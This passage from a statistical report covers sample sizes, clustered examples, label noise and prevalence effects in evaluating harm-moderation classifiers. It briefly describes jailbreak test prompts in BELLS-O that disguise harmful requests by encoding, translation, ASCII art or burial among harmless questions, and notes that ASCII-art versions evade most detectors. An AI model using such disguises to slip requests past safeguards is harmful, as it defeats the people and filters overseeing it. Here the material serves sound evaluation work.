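The rarer class limits what a test can show in both fields, so a "minimum of 100" has to mean 100 harmful examples in the category. Recall is simpler than the c statistic because its confidence interval doesn't depend on the benign examples.

The largest medical numbers, 531 and 408, mostly don't apply to harm classifiers. They are for calibration, and a classifier that only answers yes or no has no predicted risks to calibrate. They become relevant when a classifier outputs a probability that people use, for example to send uncertain posts to human reviewers.

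The closest medical match to a harm classifier is a prediction model with a cut-off, which labels everyone above a certain risk as positive. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, extended the procedure to recall, precision and other measures of yes-or-no decisions. They suggest a confidence interval no more than 0.1 wide (plus or minus 0.05) and use the same covid-19 model as an example. With the patients and target width unchanged, the formula gives a minimum of 178 events at a 30% risk cut-off, where the model's recall is 0.867, but only 19 at a 10% cut-off, where its recall is 0.988.

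A sample of 19 patients is too small, because the formula that gives it is based on the Wald interval. A model with a recall of 0.988 would catch all 19 patients about 80% of the time, and the Wilson interval for that result runs from 83% to 100%. The required sample does shrink as recall rises, but not to 19.

For the self-harm classifier, a half-width of five points requires about 13,830 random posts for recall and about 20,300 for precision. A developer who wants both has to label the larger sample, which contains about 200 self-harm posts. Each measure needs its own target, because five points is too wide to be useful for the false positive rate. It would require just 16 posts, but the interval around a rate of 1% would reach up to 6%.

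### Resampling studies of moderation test sets

No published study appears to have done for harm categories what Collins and colleagues did for diseases. The nearest precedent is *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), which combines seven existing safety datasets into one test of content moderation. Each dataset contributes about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful. Hu drew 200 random subsamples at each of three sizes (50, 100 and 150 items per dataset) and checked whether five language models kept the same ranking as on the full set.

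| Items per dataset | Same F1 ranking as the full set | Rank correlation for calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% of subsamples | 0.87 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.94 |
| 150 | 100% | 0.95 |

This result should be treated cautiously as support for a minimum of 100, for three reasons. The ranking draws on all seven datasets, so 100 items from each makes 700 in total. The five models are also far apart, with F1 scores from 0.44 to 0.82 and no two closer than three points, so they are easier to rank than the best systems in BELLS-O, which are nearly tied. And each subsample of 150 contains about three quarters of the full set, which makes agreement more likely than it would be with fresh data. The calibration result is more similar to the findings in medicine, where calibration also took more data to settle than the simpler measure did.

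In *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark for companion chatbots, the overall ranking of chatbots settled at about 200 conversations. The ranking on one skill, "calibrated challenge", needed at least 300. That skill applies to only about a fifth of conversations for the typical chatbot, so about 60 of 300 conversations are relevant to it.

A resampling study by harm category would add little to what is known about recall, because the binomial distribution already gives the spread of recall estimates for independent examples. It would be more useful for ranking classifiers, since rankings depend on how far apart real classifiers are and whether they miss the same posts.

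### Published minimums

Explicit thresholds are rare in moderation research. The best-known comes from a 2019 competition run by Jigsaw, a Google unit, to detect toxic comments without penalising comments for mentioning a group such as women or Muslims. The organisers scored an identity group only if it had more than 500 examples in the test set. The test set had 194,640 comments, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*, so a group could qualify by appearing in about 0.26% of them.

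The 500 comments include harmless ones, so if one in ten comments about a group were toxic, recall for that group could be based on about 50 examples. A minimum of 500 harmful examples would exclude every category in WildGuardTest and BELLS-O.

Medicine has moved towards requiring researchers to justify their sample size rather than meet a fixed minimum. According to *powerROC* (2025), which presents a sample size calculator, the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline now requires this justification for validation studies.

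### The case for and against a floor of 100

The best argument for a minimum of 100 harmful examples per category is that it limits the width of the confidence interval even when nobody can predict the recall. With 97 examples, the half-width is at most about ten percentage points, whatever the true recall. With 100 examples and a recall of 0.90, it is about six points. A fixed minimum is also harder to game than a calculated sample size. Under the planning formula, a developer can reduce the required number of examples from 246 to 73 by assuming a recall of 0.95 instead of 0.80.

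However, 100 examples per category is often the wrong target. It is far fewer than the 363 needed to show reliably that the self-harm classifier's recall is above 0.85, and far more than the 20 that can distinguish a recall of 0.90 from one of 0.40. It also doesn't cover benign examples.

A quota can also change what a category measures. Waibl and colleagues aimed to fill each BELLS-O category with 30 handwritten examples, 40 from existing datasets and 30 from a language model. For harm to minors, they wrote none by hand, on ethical grounds, and existing datasets had too few suitable examples, so they used more synthetic ones to reach 100. This was a reasonable way to keep the categories even, but if synthetic posts are easier to catch than real ones, the extra examples narrow the interval around a detection rate that is too high for real posts.

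A minimum of about 100 independent harmful examples is therefore defensible for reporting a category's recall as a single percentage. Categories below that minimum should still appear in the results, because the smallest categories can include some of the most serious harms. A developer with 20 examples can report that the classifier caught 18, with an interval for recall from 70% to 97%.

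## Related examples and disputed labels

The sample sizes for recall hold only if the harmful examples are independent of one another and correctly labelled. Many test sets violate at least one of these conditions, and 100 examples in a category may then provide no more evidence than 50 or 20 independent, correctly labelled ones.

### The design effect

People who build test sets often take many examples from a few sources. They paraphrase one post several times, fill a template with different names and methods, or collect twenty posts by the same forum user. A classifier that misses one of these examples will probably miss some others from the same source, so each adds less information than an example from a new source.

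Suppose a category has k sources with m harmful examples each, so that n = km. Each example scores 1 if the classifier catches it and 0 if not. If the true recall is p, each score has variance p(1 − p). Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the scores of two examples from the same source, and assume examples from different sources are uncorrelated.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all pairs. One source contributes m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of ρp(1 − p) each, so its total score has variance

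m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Adding up the k sources and dividing by n² gives the variance of measured recall:

[p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first bracket is the variance for n independent examples. The second is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish described in 1965 for surveys that interview several people in each neighbourhood. Dividing the number of examples by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would measure recall equally well:

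effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0, the effective sample size is n. If ρ is 1, the classifier always catches or misses all the examples from a source together, so the effective sample size is k, the number of sources. For values of ρ in between, the effective sample size can't exceed k/ρ, however many examples the builder adds to each source.

The table shows what 100 examples are worth:

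| Examples per source (m) | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 91 | 77 | 59 |
| 5 | 71 | 45 | 26 |
| 10 | 53 | 27 | 14 |
| 20 | 34 | 15 | 7 |

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in scores that lies between sources, so it depends on the classifier as well as the texts. A classifier that reacts to single words may give unrelated results for two paraphrases that look almost identical to a reader.

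Measuring the self-harm classifier's recall to within five points takes 145 independent examples. A developer might reach 145 by writing 29 posts and producing five versions of each. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 3, the effective sample size is 48, and the half-width is about 8.5 points. Reducing the half-width to five points would take 87 posts in five versions each, or 435 examples.

### A test on mathematics problems

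The formula is old, but planners need to know ρ before they run the test. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked whether earlier results can supply it. The main test used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each school mathematics problem into a template and fills it many times with different details. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from a varying number of templates and recorded how much one small language model's score moved between draws:

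| Templates | Problems per template | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

All four sets have 100 problems, and the ordinary interval is about 13.5 points wide for each. With ten templates, the interval contains the true score only about half the time.

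Qiu estimated ρ from 15 questions not used in the final measurement. The typical estimate was 0.74. With that value, the textbook formula predicts that going from 100 templates to ten multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.77. The measured figure was 3.52. It was higher because a draw of 100 templates uses nearly half the pool, so those draws overlap and their scores vary less than they would with an unlimited pool. Allowing for this raised the prediction to 3.49.

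The textbook factor did work for intervals, however. With ten templates, widening the ordinary interval by a factor of 2.77 raised its coverage from about half to 93%. The usual alternative, resampling whole templates from the evaluated set, reached only 85%, because ten templates are too few to estimate reliably how much templates differ.

With ρ this high, adding problems from existing templates barely improves precision. Going from five to ten problems per template lowers the standard deviation by about 2%.

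Qiu also used a programming benchmark whose tasks come from 12 software projects. On that benchmark, ρ was only about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. Results from three earlier systems were enough to predict the spread for a typical new system.

These figures are for mathematics and programming, so 0.74 should not be used for a harm test set. Qiu warns that ρ is specific to each pair of model and benchmark, but the procedure for estimating it still applies. A developer who has other classifiers' per-example results on the same harm category can estimate ρ from those results alone. Without such results, Qiu recommends a pilot with several examples from each of at least 15 sources.

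### Several texts by one person

Posts by the same author are related even if none paraphrases another, because a classifier may classify one person's writing more accurately than another's. Anglin simulated 2,000 people with 60 texts each. The classifier's success rate averaged 90% but varied between people with a standard deviation of ten points, which makes ρ about 0.1. Anglin then drew samples of 5 to 50 people.

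With about 30 texts per person, the ordinary 95% Agresti-Coull interval contained the true rate only about 65% of the time. The shortfall occurs because the design effect is about 4, so the true standard error is twice the one the ordinary method uses, and the interval extends one true standard error to either side instead of two. With about three texts per person the loss was much smaller, and a bootstrap interval that ignored authorship still contained the true rate around 92% of the time.

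Substituting the effective sample size for n in the Wilson or Agresti-Coull formula fixes most of this. Anglin adds a second correction for studies with few people, where the estimate of how much people differ is unreliable. It multiplies the effective sample size by (1.96/t)², where t comes from Student's t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of people minus one. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, the first correction brought the Agresti-Coull interval's coverage to 93.0%, and adding the second brought it to 94.7%.

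F1 has no such formula, so its interval has to be estimated with a bootstrap. When people had written about 30 texts each, resampling people and keeping all their texts gave intervals that were too narrow. Resampling people and then resampling texts within each person worked better.

Labelling texts from more people narrows the interval considerably. In Anglin's example of 400 texts with a success rate of 0.90 and ρ of 0.1, the half-width is 9.3 points if the texts come from eight people and 4.3 points if they come from 40.

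A random sample of posts from real traffic mostly avoids this problem, even if a few authors appear twice. In another of Anglin's simulations, 1,200 texts were drawn at random from the whole population, and ordinary intervals still had about 95% coverage. The problem arises when evaluators choose a few authors first and then take many posts from each.

### Rewritten prompts in BELLS-O

BELLS-O shows the same issue in a harm test set. Besides the set with 100 examples per category, Waibl and colleagues built one for jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a request to get it past a safeguard. They rewrote each of 720 base prompts (620 harmful and 100 benign) in up to nine ways, for example by encoding it, translating it into a language with little training data or burying it among harmless questions. After discarding 74 failed translations, they had 6,406 prompts, an average of 8.9 per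 base prompt.

What those 6,406 prompts are worth depends on ρ. The values of ρ in this table are assumptions:

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6,406 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | about 3,580 |
| 0.3 | 3.4 | about 1,900 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | about 1,290 |
| 1 | 8.9 | 720 |

Waibl and colleagues measured a median design effect of 1.8 on the harmful prompts, which implies a ρ of about 0.1. That is low for nine versions of the same request, probably because detection depends more on the disguise than on the request. The median system caught 96% of prompts with an altered structure but only 12% of those drawn as ASCII art, so versions of one request often get different results. Plain paraphrases differ much less from each other, so their ρ could easily be higher.

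Even a low ρ can greatly reduce the effective sample size when each source has very many examples. Waibl and colleagues built another set with BET, a tool that combines 148 attack components, by turning ten harmful requests into more than 8,000 prompts. The design effect was about 53, so those prompts give about as much information as 150 independent ones. The implied ρ is only about 0.06, but each request produced more than 800 prompts on average.

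They widened the Wilson intervals on both sets by the design effect and compared systems with a clustered version of McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts that one system catches and the other misses. All ten pairwise differences among the five systems with the highest detection rates were significant under the ordinary test, but only eight remained significant with clustering.

The design effect can't detect the influence of a source that every example shares. Waibl and colleagues generated part of their main test set with a Mistral model, and in the first run a small Mistral classifier scored well above the other systems, with a detection rate of about 97%. They suspected that it recognised the style of its own model family. After another model paraphrased the generated examples, its detection rate fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed materially. No interval would have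 shown the problem, because differences between generators can't be measured with only one generator.

### Wrong labels when harm is rare

Label errors distort measured recall far more when harm is rare. In the earlier sample of 10,000 random posts, 100 are truly self-harm and 9,900 are benign. If annotators recognise all 100 self-harm posts but wrongly label 1% of the benign ones as harmful, the test set will have 199 posts labelled harmful, and about half of those labels will be wrong.

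Suppose 199 posts are labelled harmful, but 99 of them are mislabelled. A classifier with a true recall of 0.90 catches 90 of the 100 harmful posts. If it also flags 1% of the mislabelled posts, or about one, its measured recall is 91/199, or 0.46.

In general, if π is the prevalence, p the true recall, f the false positive rate and e the share of benign examples that annotators label harmful, then

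measured recall = [πp + (1 − π)ef] / [π + (1 − π)e]

With e fixed at 1%, the result depends almost entirely on prevalence:

| Prevalence | Share of "harmful" labels that are wrong | Measured recall (true recall 0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.89 |
| 10% | 8% | 0.83 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.46 |
| 0.1% | 91% | 0.09 |

Labelling more posts only narrows the interval around the wrong value. With 199 examples, the interval already runs from about 39% to 53%, well below 90%. To keep the drop below one percentage point at a prevalence of 1%, annotators could mislabel no more than about one benign post in 9,000.

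The calculation assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent of the annotators'. Often they aren't, because the same post, such as a dark joke about suicide, can mislead both. If the classifier flagged all 99 mislabelled posts, its measured recall would be 189/199, or 0.95, which is higher than its true recall. Correlated errors like these are harder to notice than errors that produce a suspiciously low score.

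The opposite mistake, labelling harmful posts as benign, is less serious for recall. If annotators overlook ten of the 100 self-harm posts at random, the classifier catches about 81 of the remaining 90, and measured recall stays at 0.90. But if they overlook the ten posts that the classifier misses, measured recall rises to 1.00.

Nearly all the damage to measured recall comes from benign posts labelled harmful, so the cheapest remedy is to check the harmful labels. A second annotator would review 199 posts. If they made the same kind of mistake independently, about one of the 99 mislabelled posts would remain and measured recall would return to 0.89. Having three people label all 10,000 posts and taking the majority would leave about three mislabelled benign posts and cost nearly three times as much as labelling every post once and checking the harmful labels.

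Independence is the weak point again. A post that misled one careful annotator is more likely than average to mislead the next.

### More examples or more annotators

Two studies from a group at the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research examine how to divide a fixed number of ratings between more items and more raters per item. They treat disagreement among raters as a real difference of opinion, so they don't try to find one correct label for each item.

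Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, fitted a simulation to several datasets with at most a handful of ratings per item. One was the Stanford Toxicity dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people on a five-point scale. The researchers simulated one model that answered just like the human raters and another that differed slightly from them, then measured how reliably a significance test could tell the two models apart.

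The best split between items and raters depended on the measure. Fewer items with more raters, in some cases as many as 100 per item, worked better for mean absolute error, the average gap between a model's mean rating and the humans' mean rating. More items worked better for item-wise wins, the share of items on which one model is closer to the humans than the other. Homan and colleagues explain that a win is a yes-or-no outcome, and a small shift in an item's average rating rarely reverses it. With 1,000 items, finding a significant difference in mean absolute error required at least 25 raters per item.

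That simulation treated each rating as if it came from a different person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings and kept track of who gave them. Their data included the toxicity comments and DICES-350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people all rated for safety. The weaker of their two models had 30% of its responses randomly altered. The table gives the smallest total number of ratings that produced a significant result, among the budgets they tried, and the best number of raters per item at that total:

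| Measure | DICES-350: ratings | DICES-350: raters per item | Toxicity: ratings | Toxicity: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5,000 | 40 | 2,500 | 1 |
| Recall | 2,500 | 40 | 2,500 | 1 |
| F1 | 2,500 | 40 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Precision | none up to 50,000 | – | 2,500 | 1 |
| Mean absolute error | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 20 |

For the toxicity comments, the measures based on a single majority label worked best with one rater per comment and as many comments as possible. For DICES-350, recall and F1 worked best with about 60 conversations and 40 raters per conversation.

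The toxicity result may partly reflect the data, which has only five ratings per comment, so resampling can't show what a larger panel would have added. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES-350 down to five raters, its results looked more like the toxicity ones. The DICES-350 result also depends on the share of responses altered. With 20% altered instead of 30%, recall did not reach significance even with 50,000 ratings.

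On the toxicity comments, the smallest sufficient number of ratings for recall also rose, from 500 to 2,500, when the simulation accounted for the same people having rated all 20 comments in a batch. This is a design effect. Ratings within a batch are correlated because a strict annotator is strict on every comment in it.

Neither study measures recall for a single harm category. Pandita and colleagues average their "recall" over all label classes, including the harmless one, and a test of whether two models differ does not give a confidence interval. For a category with a clear yes-or-no rule, the toxicity result seems the better guide, and most of the budget should go to new examples, with second ratings for the posts labelled harmful. Where reasonable people disagree about what is harmful, a single rating depends mostly on who gave it, so it is worth paying for more raters per example.

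### When annotators disagree about the category

How much people disagree varies enormously between categories. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, asked annotators at Cisco to label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The annotators had a detailed rulebook for each category, which for harassment ran to more than 300 lines. Berlin and Swanda then counted how often three annotators failed to agree unanimously on whether the user intended that type of harm, and did the same for three language models with the same rulebooks:

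| Category | Annotators not unanimous, per 1,000 | Language models not unanimous, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

Labels were disputed in 118 of the 392 conversations for non-violent crime (301 per 1,000) and in nine for hate speech. The hate speech result looks better than it is, because HarmBench has no hate speech category and has few cases that could be disputed. If only 20 of the conversations were plausibly hate speech, nine disputes would cover nearly half of them.

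Much of the trouble with labelling non-violent crime came from piracy. The rulebook counted piracy as a crime, but only one of four annotators flagged a request for a way to download a copyrighted film for free. Berlin and Swanda found about 100 similar cases. Out of 392 conversations, the category therefore has about 100 more examples if the labels follow the rulebook rather than the majority of annotators.

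Those 100 labels are related in the same way as paraphrases. One decision settles them all, so they are closer to a single disagreement than to 100. Extra annotators would not have helped if most shared the view that piracy isn't really crime.

A dispute like this can change measured recall more than sampling error does. For example, a category might contain 100 piracy requests and 100 requests about other crimes. A classifier that flags 90 of the other crimes but none of the piracy has a recall of 0.90 if piracy doesn't count and 0.45 if it does, and both confidence intervals would be fairly narrow.

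Annotators also tended to file each conversation under one category when several applied. When a user requested a note insulting a Jewish classmate with racial slurs, two of four annotators did not label the request as harassment, probably because they thought of it as hate speech. This habit leaves overlapping categories with fewer labelled examples, and it makes a classifier that correctly reports both categories look worse.

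Berlin and Swanda conclude that the remedy is a more exact definition, and that language models apply long rulebooks more faithfully than people do. The agreement figures only partly support the second claim, since models can agree on the same mistake. The case for settling the definition first is stronger. Berlin and Swanda had one language model label the conversations under six definitions of non-violent crime, including OpenAI's and Meta's, and the labels from any two definitions differed on between 209 and 587 conversations per 1,000. A count of "non-violent crime" examples therefore means little without the definition used.

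Some builders avoid the problem by keeping only examples that everyone agrees on. Waibl and colleagues restricted BELLS-O to clear cases, and two authors approved every example in the main input set. If annotators dispute 30% of the candidates, a developer who wants 145 undisputed harmful examples must start with about 207. A bigger drawback is that the remaining examples are probably easier to classify.

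Suppose a classifier catches 133 of a category's 140 undisputed examples and 36 of its 60 disputed ones. Recall is 0.95 on the undisputed examples and 0.85 on all 200. This gap is about twice the half-width of the 95% confidence interval for the full set. Reporting both figures, with the number of examples behind each, shows readers how much the result depends on the disputed labels.

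## How the share of harmful examples changes the scores, and how many benign examples are needed

A developer can measure recall without benign posts, but a classifier that flagged everything would have perfect recall. Moderators who review flagged posts also care how many are false alarms, which depends on the false positive rate and on how common the harm is.

### Precision at different prevalences

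As before, π is the prevalence, p the recall and f the false positive rate. Out of n posts, nπ are harmful, and the classifier flags nπp of them. The other n(1 − π) are benign, and it flags n(1 − π)f of those. In the formula for precision, n cancels out:

precision = πp / [πp + (1 − π)f]

Combining this with recall gives

F1 = 2p / [p + 1 + f(1 − π)/π]

For the self-harm classifier, with its recall of 0.90 and false positive rate of 0.01, the formulas give:

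| Prevalence | True positives per 100,000 posts | False positives per 100,000 posts | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The classifier is the same in every row. At a prevalence of 0.1%, there are 999 benign posts for each harmful one, so flagging 1% of the benign posts produces about ten false alarms per harmful post. At 0.04%, the rate of self-harm that Markov and colleagues found in user prompts, precision would be about 3.5%.

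The formula is easier to reason with as odds. The ratio of true to false positives is

[π/(1 − π)] × (p/f)

For this classifier p/f is 90, so at a prevalence of 1% a flag raises the odds that an example is harmful from 1:99 to 90:99. Halving the false positive rate doubles the odds after a flag and raises precision from 48% to 65%. Raising recall from 0.90 to 1 multiplies those odds by only 1.11 and raises precision to 50%. When harm is rare, a developer who wants better precision should therefore work on the false positive rate.

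### Which measures change with prevalence

Recall and the false positive rate don't change with prevalence, because each is calculated from only one class, harmful or benign. Balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and one minus the false positive rate, doesn't change either, and is 0.945 for the self-harm classifier in every row of the table. The ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the flagging threshold moves, and the area under it also don't change with prevalence.

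Accuracy, precision, F1 and average precision all change with the share of harmful examples. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) sorted 22 measures by whether they depend on this share and found that 11 do and 11 don't. Those that do include the Matthews correlation coefficient and Cohen's kappa, which people often recommend for imbalanced data. For a classifier with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10, the Matthews coefficient fell from 0.704 when 50% of examples were harmful to 0.074 when 0.1% were.

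Accuracy can rise as harmful examples get rarer. For the same classifier it rose from 0.85 to 0.90, because at low prevalence accuracy depends almost entirely on how well the classifier handles benign cases. Baygin and colleagues compared a model with a program that flags nothing, at a prevalence of 1%. The program is 99% accurate. The model finds 80 of 100 positive cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, so its accuracy is only 94.9%. Balanced accuracy ranks them correctly, with 0.875 for the model and 0.5 for the program.

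They also scored 100 positive and 100 negative cases, then repeated each negative case 99 times to lower the prevalence from 50% to 1%. The area under the ROC curve stayed at 0.866, while average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. An average precision of 0.354 is still far better than chance, since a random ranking would score roughly the prevalence, or 0.01.

All of this assumes that each class keeps the same kinds of examples. Copying the negatives guarantees this, but the kinds of examples can change in real traffic. If a celebrity's suicide fills a platform with news reports and condolences, the prevalence of self-harm content may fall while the benign posts get much harder to classify, which will raise the false positive rate.

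### Converting scores to another prevalence

Because the formula uses only recall, the false positive rate and prevalence, a developer can measure the first two on one mix of examples and calculate precision for another. Williams (2021), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, applied this to the whole precision-recall curve. He trained a simple classifier on artificial data, measured its curve on 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives, and used that to predict the curve for 500 positives and 5,000 negatives. The prediction agreed well with the curve he measured on a test set of that mix.

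The conversion also makes it possible to compare scores from test sets with different mixes. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, proposed calculating precision, F1 and average precision at a fixed reference prevalence π₀, whatever the prevalence in the test set. Their formula multiplies the false positives by a correction factor:

precision at π₀ = TP / [TP + FP × π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))]

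Suppose the self-harm classifier flags 900 of 1,000 harmful posts and 10 of 1,000 benign ones. At a reference prevalence of 1%, the factor is 99, so the 10 false positives count as 990. Precision is then 900/1,890, or 48%.

Siblini and colleagues work in payment fraud detection, where the share of fraud can change tenfold from one day to the next. A drop in F1 might mean that the model has got worse or only that there was less fraud. Calculating F1 at a fixed prevalence separates these two causes. They also suggest writing a reference prevalence into contracts, so that a vendor doesn't breach a guarantee just because fraud became rarer.

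Choosing the reference mix is harder. *ImDrug* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for drug discovery, uses a "balanced F1" calculated as if all classes were equally common. Its value doesn't depend on the mix in the test set, so the benchmark can keep all its data instead of cutting every class down to the size of the rarest. But no moderation service receives traffic that is half self-harm. The self-harm classifier's balanced F1 of 0.94 therefore doesn't predict its performance in deployment, where half its flags would be wrong.

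Siblini and colleagues make much the same objection to arbitrary reference prevalences. They ranked 30 models by several measures on four datasets where positives made up less than 1% of cases. When average precision and F1 were calculated at a reference of 50%, their rankings agreed more with those from the area under the ROC curve than with those from the ordinary versions of the same measures. The recalculated measures penalised false alarms less heavily than the originals. They advise setting the reference close to the real prevalence or, before deployment, to the lowest prevalence the developer expects.

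The reference prevalence can also decide which classifier scores higher. Suppose a second classifier has a recall of only 0.70 but a false positive rate of 0.1%. At a prevalence of 50%, its F1 is 0.82, compared with 0.94 for the self-harm classifier. At 1%, its F1 is 0.78, compared with 0.62. The ranking reverses at a prevalence of about 3%. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* that the ranking can reverse for average precision too, and warned that researchers could pick the prevalence that most favours their own method. They recommend plotting F1 against prevalence instead of reporting a single value. Publishing recall and the false positive rate, with the counts behind them, is even more useful because readers can then calculate precision at whatever prevalence applies.

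### ROC curves or precision-recall curves

Researchers disagree about whether to use the ROC curve or the precision-recall curve to judge classifiers when the class is rare. Both curves require a classifier that outputs a score, and researchers usually summarise each one by the area under the curve.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots mislead people on imbalanced data. They compare a set of 10 positive and 10 negative cases with one of 5 positives and 15 negatives. The classifier has a recall of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.4 on both, so its point on the ROC plot is the same, but its precision is 0.6 on the first set and 0.33 on the second. They say ROC plots mislead because readers see a small false positive rate as harmless, even though it can produce many false positives when there are many negatives.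 Precision directly measures the share of flagged cases that are correct.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) argue in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* that the ROC curve does not mislead when classes are imbalanced. They simulated three classifiers of different quality on 10,000 cases, with positives making up 50%, 10% or 1%, and repeated this 1,000 times. The typical area under the ROC curve stayed constant and always ranked the three classifiers correctly, while the area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically with the share of positives. At the same point on the ROC curve, precision was 0.87 when 10% of cases were positive and 0.39 when 1% were. In their view, the ROC curve describes the classifier itself, while the precision-recall curve describes how it performs on one particular dataset.

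They also tried three simple ways to remove the effect of prevalence from the area under the precision-recall curve: subtracting a random classifier's score, dividing by that score, and rescaling so that a random classifier scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. None of them worked, because the effect depends on the shape of each classifier's curve. Comparing average precision between test sets with different shares of harmful examples therefore requires recalculating the whole curve.

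McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the idea that imbalance should decide the matter at all. They set the threshold at the score of each harmful example in turn and average over all of them:

ROC area = 1 − average of FPR

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR / share of all examples flagged)

The ROC area weights the false positive rate equally at every threshold. Average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, divides that rate by the share of posts flagged, so a given rate counts 100 times as much when the classifier flags 0.1% of posts as when it flags 10%. Correcting a mistake among the highest-scoring posts therefore improves average precision more than correcting one further down, but both corrections improve the ROC area equally. Average precision is the better measure if moderators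 only have time for the highest-scoring posts, because mistakes there matter most. If a missed post could lead to a death, the ROC area is better, because harmful posts with low scores matter more, however rare they are.

The weighting can favour groups with higher prevalence. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, with 5% and 1% positives, and repeatedly chose whichever small change to the scores most improved the metric for both groups combined. Choosing by ROC area improved both groups about equally, but choosing by average precision favoured the group with more positives, and in one version of the experiment the other group got worse. Results on real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence and clearer where prevalence differed a lot. A developer who tunes a harm classifier on average precision across several languages might therefore neglect the languages in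 which the harm is rare.

The two sides agree on the mathematics, and the case against choosing average precision just because a class is rare seems convincing. But the full ROC area is also a poor summary for moderation. Brabec and colleagues object that most of it covers false positive rates above 5%. At a rate of 5% and a prevalence of 1%, even a classifier with perfect recall would have a precision of only 17%. Richardson and colleagues suggest calculating the ROC area only up to a chosen false positive rate, and use 10% as their example. For a harm classifier, 1% would be a more useful limit. Once a developer has fixed the threshold, neither area is needed, because recall and the false positive rate at that threshold describe how the classifier will behave.

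### How many benign examples the false positive rate needs

A test set with 100 harmful and 100 benign posts measures the self-harm classifier's recall to within about six points, but says almost nothing about its precision in use. The classifier will flag one of the benign posts on average. Suppose it catches 90 of the harmful ones and the developer calculates precision at a prevalence of 1%:

| False positives among 100 benign posts | Chance of this result | Calculated precision |
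|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 48% |
| 2 | 18% | 31% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 23% or less |

The absolute error in the false positive rate is tiny, but the error in precision depends on how large that error is relative to the rate. Brabec and colleagues define the relative errors of recall and the false positive rate as the half-width of each confidence interval divided by the estimate. They proved that if both true values lie inside their intervals, the possible values of precision at any prevalence span a range no wider than the larger of the two relative errors.

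In their example, a classifier has a recall of 0.6, plus or minus 0.06, and a false positive rate of 0.001, plus or minus 0.0001. Both relative errors are 10%, so the range for precision is at most ten percentage points wide. If the false positive rate is instead known only to plus or minus 0.0005 (one twentieth of a percentage point), its relative error is 50% and the limit on the width rises to 50 points. The actual range is narrower, but at a prevalence of about 0.145%, where it is widest, precision could still be anywhere from 34% to 66%.

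The number of benign examples follows from the standard error, which has the same form as for recall: √(f(1 − f)/N) with N independent benign examples. Dividing by f gives the relative standard error r, and solving for N gives

N = (1 − f) / (f r²)

Estimating a false positive rate of 1% with a relative standard error of 10% requires 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.01), or 9,900, benign examples. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the same relative standard error requires about 100,000.

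| False positive rate | Relative standard error of 30% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 211 | 475 | 1,900 |
| 1% | 1,100 | 2,475 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 11,100 | 24,975 | 99,900 |

When the false positive rate is low, estimating it with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 false positives, 20% takes about 25, and 30% takes about 11. The lower the rate, the more benign examples are needed to produce that many false positives. Brabec and colleagues point out that at a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 benign examples yield only about ten false positives. The count could easily be 4 or 17 by chance.

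A relative standard error of 10% is not especially strict. The 95% interval extends about 20% either side of the estimate, so for a false positive rate of 1% it runs from 0.8% to 1.2%. Narrowing it to 0.9% to 1.1% would take about 38,000 benign examples.

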